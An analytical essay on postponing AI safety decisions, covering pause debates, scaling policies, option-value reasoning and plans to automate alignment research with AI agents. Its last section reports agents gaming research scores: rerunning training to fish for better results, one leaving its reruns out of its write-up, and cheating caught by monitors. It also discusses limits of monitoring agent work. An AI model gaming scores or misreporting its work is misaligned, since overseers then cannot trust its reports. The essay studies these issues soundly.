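# Postponing hard AI safety decisions until capabilities arrive, and whether it works

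## What it means to postpone a safety decision

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence often postpone disputed safety decisions until the technology is closer. An AI company may put off deciding what protections a far more capable model would need, and a defence ministry may put off deciding whether to field a weapon that picks its own targets. A deferral, in this sense, is a decision left open with a stated or implied promise to make it later.

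A well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which set out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, quoted that sentence in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and replied: "We agree. That point is now." The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

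No pause came. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the work was "still charging ahead", although the public had grown more uneasy and the White House had pressed technology executives into making safety commitments. In August 2026 OpenAI did stop part of its training for two weeks, and in September the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

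### The parts of a deferral

OpenAI and the institute agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both thought that outsiders might need to review training runs in advance. Their disagreement is easier to see if we divide the deferral into five parts. The first is the question left open. The interim default is whatever may go on while the question stays open. The trigger is the date, event or measurement that should reopen the question. The planned response is what people intend to do once the trigger arrives. The last part is whoever decides whether the trigger has arrived and what to do about it.

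| Part | OpenAI, February 2023 | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question left open | Should outsiders review a training run before it starts, and should leading labs limit the growth of their computing power? | The same |
| Interim default | Training and release go on | No training beyond the level of GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Trigger | "At some point" | Now |
| Planned response | Independent review; an agreed limit on growth | Shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts; new regulators |
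| Who decides | Not stated, though a limit would need several labs to agree | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly |

The trigger is the weakest part of OpenAI's version. "At some point" doesn't name an event that anyone could look for, so the institute could declare that the point had arrived and OpenAI could carry on training without breaking its word. The same document is firmer on independent audits before the release of new systems. OpenAI promised more detail about them "later this year", so a reader could check in December whether the detail had appeared.

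A vague trigger matters more when the person watching for it would lose money by seeing it. In another passage, OpenAI promised to change its plans for releasing models "significantly" if the balance between their upsides and downsides shifted, but it would judge that balance itself. Astral Codex Ten's essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the company to an oil firm that continues normal business while planning to get everything right at some indefinite later date. The essay suggested that even an honest firm of this sort might let its bottom line bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never comes. That is a suspicion about motive. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made "planning in a vacuum" difficult. This explains why the company could not name a date, but not why it named no observable sign.

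The planned response can also fail because nobody has built it. By November 2025 OpenAI routinely used outside testing, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described this as "evaluations conducted on frontier models", which can only happen once a model has been trained. Something closer to the review OpenAI mentioned in 2023 appeared in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic, which Amodei heads, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. The evaluators had started work by November. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. So part of the response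 arrived about three and a half years after OpenAI first mentioned it, but as continuous access rather than a review that a company must pass before training begins.

One can build a safety measure now and decide later whether to use it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked for roughly this in a 2026 letter, which called on the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed (Fortune, 2026). This would leave open whether to slow down, but provide the means to do it.

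A decision can stay postponed even when everyone involved favours acting, because each of them is waiting for someone else. OpenAI's limit on computing power required an agreement among competitors. Amodei's 2026 plan also depends on others after its first step. Industry-wide limits need government support, partly for legal reasons, and global limits need the cooperation of authoritarian states. David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

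### What goes on in the meantime

A question can stay open for years, and the interim default settles what happens during them. It takes one of three forms:

- Stop until decided. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
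- Continue until decided. OpenAI went on training new models after 2023 while the question of advance review stayed open.
- Continue up to a limit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, development goes on until a model reaches a stated level of ability, at which point the company must have stated safeguards in place.

Whether a measure is a stop or a limit depends on the activity being described. In its letter, the institute asked for a stop to training models beyond GPT-4, which amounts to a limit on AI development in general. A week later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute insisted that the call did not imply a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. OpenAI's hold of August 2026 was likewise a stop to its largest training run but only a limit on its training overall, since smaller runs continued.

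The default also determines who has to produce the evidence. The institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, so the developer would have to persuade others. Under OpenAI's 2023 approach, the developer could proceed, and anyone who wanted a change had to show that the balance had shifted. The evidence in 2023 was so thin that neither side could have persuaded the other, so whichever default was in force would have decided the outcome.

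### Refusals, delays and bans

OpenAI rejected a permanent halt to AGI development in the same document in which it deferred another decision. It did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Because the company had considered the question and answered no, critics could dispute its answer immediately. They have less to argue with when a company defers a decision, because its official position is that the time for the argument has not come.

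A decision can also be postponed without any promise to return to it. Berkowitz reported that in September 2026 members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep the chamber in session so that it could act on AI. A legislature that goes home without acting has postponed the matter, but it hasn't committed to when or whether it will take it up again, so nobody can later accuse it of breaking its word. OpenAI's statement that independent review "may be important" is a borderline case, because it is a forecast that at most implies a promise. The company's sentence about changing its release plans, however, was a conditional promise.

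A permanent ban settles the question against development instead of postponing it. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing both to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal, but these are separate measures. Legislators who impose a pause expect to revisit the decision, while those who impose a ban make no promise to do so, even though a later legislature could repeal it.

Real positions mix these types. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is a plain refusal. He then added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is a deferral. The trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, and the company also makes the decision.

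### Scaling policies

If the default is to continue up to a limit, somebody has to write the limit down. AI companies do this in scaling policies, which are published frameworks of capability thresholds and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers the safeguards, such as enough hacking skill to do severe damage. The company makes what is usually called an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches the threshold, certain protections will be in place. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2023) introduced a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, calling it a "living document" on how it would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its models.

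A scaling policy is a large improvement on the February 2023 sentence. It replaces "at some point" with a threshold that a company can try to measure, and it specifies a response. But the company that wants to release the model still judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Companies write these policies before the capability exists mainly because safeguards take time to build. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI explained that it had so far been confident its models were safe because they were not capable enough in areas like biology and cybersecurity to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon. A company that began designing safeguards only when a model crossed the threshold would have a dangerous model and no safeguards ready for it.

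A company is also more willing to promise to restrain a model it has not built than a finished one awaiting release, because it gives up very little by making the promise early. The promise is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do when keeping it requires giving up more. New laws have since given companies another reason to put such promises in writing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

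### The Collingridge dilemma

OpenAI conceded in its first framework that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It was setting limits on dangers it could not yet observe. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

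Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now that the harms are known, those changes are hard to make. Collingridge attributed much of the difficulty to interdependence, because changing one developed technology means changing many others. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight another obstacle he identified, competition between firms or states, which narrows the options and makes the people involved less critical. A later section on momentum discusses how these obstacles build up.

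The dilemma supports arguments both for and against waiting. One argument for waiting is that people know too little early on to decide well. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He judges any slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. The argument against waiting is that control gets harder in the meantime. By September 2026, Berkowitz observed, most people realised that there was too much money at stake to simply stop.

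Amodei's two essays leave no obvious moment at which a full stop would have been both useful and possible. But it would be a little unfair to conclude that, in his view, a pause went straight from premature to impossible. He writes that he "continue[s]" to think a stop infeasible, so he is not reporting that a chance was lost, and he does want to slow down now that there is something to study.

Waiting does not by itself produce knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of regulation, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and adjust their lives around it. In 2023, OpenAI argued for gradual release on similar grounds, so that society could learn "while the stakes are relatively low". Stopping until a decision is made therefore preserves control but may teach people little, while continuing until then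 teaches them a good deal but reduces control. A limit is meant to preserve some control while still allowing some learning.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much flexibility to pay for without the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out, since in 1908 no one could have predicted the air pollution to come or estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy argues instead that knowledge comes by degrees, and that once people can foresee the dangers of failure with some reliability, those dangers can justify slow development.

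The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. According to the law review article, regulators have done well where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with most pollution, and where a few competent organisations ran hazardous systems with safety built in, as in aviation and nuclear power. They have struggled with newly identified mechanisms of harm and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. Advanced AI resembles both the successes and the failures. A handful of companies train the leading models, so a regulator would know which companies to oversee, but the models' abilities are extremely diffuse. Even in the successful cases, control usually came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and the article counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not collapse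 suddenly or irreversibly during the delay.

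## When waiting is worth it: a calculation

Croy complained that Collingridge gave people no way to judge how much flexibility is worth having. Economists had taken up a version of that problem a few years before Collingridge's book. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. The argument depends on one choice being irreversible. People can spare a forest this year and fell it next year, but they can't undo the felling. If they will know more next year, sparing the forest is worth more than its expected payoff. The difference is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

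### Option value

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a simple example of a government deciding whether to preserve a forest or clear it for farming. The government knows what the crops would earn but not whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest for good yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later yields 140 either way.

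Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that commits today to permanent preservation can expect 190. If it preserves the forest for now and decides once it knows how valuable the forest is, it can expect 230, because it will keep a valuable forest (320) and clear a poor one (140). The option value is the difference, 40.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If A and B are the uncertain later payoffs of two choices, and E stands for the expected value, then

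option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The first term is the payoff from learning first and choosing afterwards, and the second is the payoff from choosing now based on the averages. The difference is never negative, since someone who learns first can still make the choice they would have made anyway. This holds even for people who are indifferent to risk, as does Henry's result. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had plugged in the averages.

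The formula gives an option value of zero if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and even a positive value may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to price the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

People have used the same reasoning to argue for postponing limits on greenhouse gases, because climate science is advancing quickly and nobody can recover money spent on controls. The OECD points out that warming may be irreversible too, and that it continues while governments wait. Postponing a decision doesn't always mean postponing the activity. In the forest example, the government that waits leaves the trees standing. A company that leaves a safety question open while it trains larger models keeps its choice open only if it could and would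 stop later. If it pauses training until it decides, it gives up whatever good the models would have done in those years.

### Going ahead with a promise to look again

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable a promise to stop must be. An activity brings a gain of 10 now. With probability 0.7, it later proves harmless and brings another 10. With probability 0.3, it proves harmful and causes a loss of 60 unless someone stops it, which yields 0. The revisit probability, r, is the chance that people reopen the decision and stop the activity if it proves harmful.

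| Policy | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and never revisit | 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −11 | −1 |
| Go ahead and always stop if harmful | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 17 |
| Go ahead and stop with probability r if harmful | 10 | −11 + 18r | −1 + 18r |
| Hold back, find out, start only if harmless | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |

In this example, going ahead beats holding back if −1 + 18r is greater than 7, so r must exceed 0.44. A promise to revisit therefore has to work nearly half the time to be worth relying on.

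That is harder than it may sound, because r is the product of three chances: that someone notices the trigger has arrived, that a response is ready if they notice, and that whoever decides is free to act if both of those hold. If the chances are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, r is 0.448 and going ahead is worth 7.06, just above the 7 for holding back. If each chance is 0.7, r is only 0.343 and going ahead is worth about 5.2, so holding back is better. Raising one of them to 0.9 would still leave r slightly too low, at 0.441.

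Some evidence suggests that none of the three is close to certain for AI. On noticing, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which companies can neither show that risks are low nor convince others that they are high. Karnofsky, who helped devise scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, expects companies to spend a long time in that zone. OpenAI's two proposals of 2023 ran into the other difficulties, since outside review took years to arrive and a limit on computing power needed rivals to agree.

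Some supporters of scaling policies were more hopeful. In a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one estimated that very good policies would reduce risk tenfold. The commenter based this on the chance of getting evidence, before a catastrophe, of dangerous capabilities and of how hard it is to make models behave as intended, and assumed that companies and governments would implement the policies very well. In the example, this roughly corresponds to setting the chance of noticing at 0.9 and treating the other two as certain.

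The three chances also affect one another, so each has to be conditional on the ones before it. An alarming incident would make the danger easy to notice and would probably free people to act. Weak evidence might convince a company's own researchers but not its competitors or a legislature, so the chance of noticing the danger could be high while the chance of being free to act is low.

The result depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 600 instead of 60, r would have to exceed 0.94, and each of the three chances would have to be about 0.98. If it were 33 or less, going ahead would be the better choice even if nobody ever revisited the issue. People who disagree about how bad the worst outcome of AI could be will therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, even if they agree on everything else.

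The example assumes a fixed r, but in practice r tends to fall as people invest in the activity and come to depend on it. It leaves out false alarms, in which people stop something harmless and lose the 10. It also allows only a full start or a full stop, and the classic result about option value is less general when people can choose how far to go.

The calculation's largest omission is probably rivalry. Holding back is worth 7 only if no one else causes the harm. A company that holds back while its rivals go ahead loses the early gain and may suffer the harm anyway, so the comparison fits a whole society, or companies acting together, much better than one company acting alone.

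### What people can learn while holding back

The figure of 7 for holding back rests on the assumption that people can find out whether the activity is harmful without engaging in it. If they can learn this only by going ahead, those who held back will know no more when the later period comes. Starting then would lose 11 on average, so they would decline, and holding back is worth 0. Going ahead now is better if −1 + 18r is greater than 0, so r need only exceed about 0.06. Even three chances of 0.4 each would be enough, since they multiply to 0.064.

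| Revisit probability needed for going ahead to win | Possible loss of 60 | Possible loss of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back reveals the answer | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Holding back reveals nothing | 0.06 | 0.91 |

For a possible loss of 60 and almost any realistic r, the assumption about learning determines whether waiting is worth it. That assumption matters much less for a catastrophe. Someone who fears a loss of 600 needs a very reliable promise to stop, whether or not they would learn anything by holding back.

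The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If holding back reveals the answer with probability s, it is worth 7s. With three chances of 0.7, going ahead is better unless s is above about 0.74. People can clearly learn something without more capable models, so the useful question is how much they can learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In the paper's main case, the best plan is to adopt slowly, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as the risk of disaster looks smaller.

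In the illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Second, when output will grow quickly for a long time, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result depends on the damage being large, and it is most extreme when growth is close to the discount rate, which they set at 4 percent. I would not read the 60 years as a forecast.

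They also find that private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For instance, AI that spreads disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. In the worked example, a company that counted only 20 of the 60 as its own loss would go ahead even if it never expected to revisit the decision.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they mention the alternative as a subject for future work. Gans (2024) explores that alternative in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm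 rises with the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Learning in the lab is never a reason to adopt AI faster, but learning by doing is one if people can reverse adoption. In that case, even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should sometimes adopt it to find out, unless the planner is too pessimistic. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to try AI on a limited scale.

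Gans thinks laboratories work well when conditions inside resemble those outside, as in drug testing, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

Both models concern the use of AI, but much of the dispute about pausing concerns training. A company can train a powerful model and study it for months before releasing it. That study is lab learning and supports delaying release, but the company has already gone ahead with training. Gans's argument for faster adoption therefore doesn't directly apply to training larger models, and evidence that researchers need a capable model to study doesn't show that the public needs to use it.

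Karnofsky writes that some of the key risks may not emerge until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study and fix in advance. If so, people learn little by holding back early, and s is low. But unless more capable AI can help produce a response quickly, the chance of having one ready is low too, because it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody has been able to examine. That makes the promise to stop later look less reliable.

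### Pausing in 2023 or later

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a moratorium would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4. Amodei's later comparison with bacteria makes much the same claim. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, supported conditional commitments for a more political reason. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him alone, but he thought a much broader consensus was possible around pausing under stated conditions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

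In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from the implied commitment to pause on its own, a change Karnofsky had pushed for. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussed whether the choice made in 2023 had been right. One critic recalled that some people in AI safety, including the critic, had wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to slow it directly, mainly by limiting the computing power used for training. Others thought it was too early to ask for that, and worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on commitments that the tests would trigger. The critic guessed that around 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into these tests and commitments.

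A defender of the policies replied that, even with hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at the point the original policies implied. The defender argued that pausing in 2023 would have prevented a lot of alignment research and general learning about AI while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. In terms of the example, the defender thinks holding back in 2023 would have revealed little and going ahead for a few more years was nearly harmless.

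The critic agreed with the defender that a sudden global pause had never looked feasible, and thought a short one would have been valuable mainly for making later pauses more likely. The defender had also anticipated a different objection, that a pause was perhaps politically possible in 2023 and that postponing it ensured it would not stay possible, but the critic did not hold this view. Ideally, the critic would have halted progress at about the level of ability expected in early 2027. Until then, the critic wanted measures such as legal liability for harms, taxes on AI chips and moratoriums on new data centres, which would slow development somewhat and put governments in a better position to slow it further.

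This argument is better than the one about a lost moment because it treats r as depending on what people do first. If early restrictions had raised r from 0.343 to 0.5, the value of going ahead in the worked example would have risen by about 2.8. The restrictions would then have been worth having as long as their downsides came to less than 2.8, even if nobody learned anything from them.

It is unclear whether governments would have adopted such restrictions. Karnofsky's own account gives the critic some support, since he says that scaling policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. This was a few months after the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first warned publicly of catastrophic risks, and shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. But even at their peak, those prospects may have been too poor. The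 defender had seen attempts to slow AI make little progress, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards had changed how companies behaved and influenced legislation such as California's SB 53. The critic doubted that conditional commitments would become the basis of much regulation.

I think the defender is right about a full pause in 2023, which even the critic didn't think was achievable. The case against smaller early restrictions is weaker, because they would still have allowed most of the learning. OpenAI's training hold and the lab heads' endorsement of a slower pace, both later in 2026, also make it harder to claim that there was no willingness to slow down. They fit the view that restraint becomes easier to get once the danger is visible, but both were voluntary.

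## Leaving hard problems for more capable AI to help solve

Whether to postpone a decision depends partly on whether a response will be ready once the danger appears. Some people expect AI itself to supply that response. They think researchers can leave parts of alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), security or governance unsolved for now, because more capable models will help to solve them. This is an odd kind of deferral. A government that waits for better climate science expects the research to come from scientists, separately from the warming. Here, the more capable models are both the trigger for action and part of the planned response, so the two arrive together.

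In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

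The plan is still popular. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", and that it thinks this will let its monitoring, alignment and security measures keep up with the models' abilities. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes and criticises a fuller version of the plan. Researchers would use AI agents to build the case that each new generation of agents is safe, automate more of the research as the agents improve, and hand over primary responsibility to them once they outperform people at every relevant task.

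Leaving hard safety problems for more capable AI can work only if AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous. People must also be able to tell whether the research is any good, and have enough time to use it before the danger arrives.

### Whether the help comes before the danger

AI can already do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The best methods closed 26 percent (for sycophancy)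 to 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen.

In the same study, 28 people with experience in AI safety were each paid to spend up to eight hours on methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human participants, so a safety team can afford many attempts.

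An earlier Anthropic experiment produced an even larger gap, on a problem the Superalignment team had worked on. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training AI smarter than themselves. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers took seven days to recover 23 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

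Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the 28 researchers, did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

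One of the two questions bears on safety. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well they can be controlled. The agent did all the engineering without help and made a minor finding that interested the reviewers, but its judgement was poor. It had planned 42 hours of exploration but dropped its other hypotheses and settled on a method after five. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but their complaints were largely objective.

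Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested an intermediate case, a task with a clear score that still required a new idea. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

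This is a harsh standard, because the human method was a published success that most human researchers with the same budget presumably would not have found either. But for safety research the result is, if anything, too encouraging, because a new training method is easier to score than most alignment work.

These results could soon be out of date, but the newest models haven't closed the gap yet. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

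Inside a company, people can supply the judgement that agents lack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it, rating none of it as fully autonomous.

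The 26 percent figure is an AI's rating of how much of the work AI does, not a measure of how much faster the research goes or how much the tasks matter. It covers all AI development, so Claude's share of safety research could be higher or lower.

Whether AI can help with safety before it becomes dangerous depends on the danger, because a model can become very dangerous in one field before it can reliably do fairly ordinary AI research. In August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Owen and Bye report that in a later round of the Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra still failed to match the human training method, although it had apparently memorised the published paper.

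This may not matter much for security work. Finding a weakness to fix it takes largely the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so models become helpful and dangerous at about the same time. OpenAI's expectation is most plausible there. But skill at breaking into networks doesn't make a model good at working out whether another model is deceiving its developers.

### Checking the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a careful and hopeful account of how AI could help with alignment research. He argues that people can evaluate some kinds of this research much more easily than others, and he is especially optimistic about work that they can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. Researchers could automate a huge amount of that work first, then use the results to help safely automate the rest, which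 he calls conceptual alignment research. His companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, calls automated alignment research the most important way to use AI for safety.

The August study by Chen and colleagues supports the first half of this plan. In a follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The hand-over plan depends on weaker models improving stronger ones in this way. But the score covered only the ten faults the researchers already knew how to measure.

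Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks" that people find hard to supervise. AI agents doing these tasks could make mistakes that their supervisors don't catch, and the mistakes could add up to a safety assessment that is convincing but catastrophically wrong. This could happen even if the agents weren't sabotaging the research.

Small versions of the problem have already appeared. When the two models in the Epoch test struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. In the study of alignment faults, monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those cases also involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score.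 None of the methods that the researchers reported as winners came from cheating.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents started with bold claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. But one agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". An honest error like that could do more damage in safety research than a faked success. A company might release a model based on a result like "We looked for signs of deception and found none".

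Owen and Bye could tell that the claims were inflated because they had a human method to compare them with. An unsolved alignment problem has no known answer to compare against. Other AI models could do some of the checking. In the study of the two papers, an AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in each of about fifteen rounds, often for the reasons that the human experts later gave. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. The agents also made little use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats and carrying on.

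People can't check everything themselves. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring of its agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and around 50 of them reach a human reviewer. That system looks for dangerous actions, not bad research, but anyone who hands research to thousands of agents will face a similar ratio.

### Time to use the help

The models that speed up safety research also speed up the rest of AI research. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR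 guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is shaky because it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the work from accelerating further over the next year.

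A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment, because developers can measure capabilities by something as objective as revenue and can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and some failures would be final. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, in which agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. More serious faults may show up only after a model has worked on a task for days.

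In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI makes easily checked work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If 90 percent of capability research is easy to check, it will go about 5.3 times as fast. If only half of safety research is easy to check, it will go about 1.8 times as fast. Safety research would speed up but still fall behind capability research.

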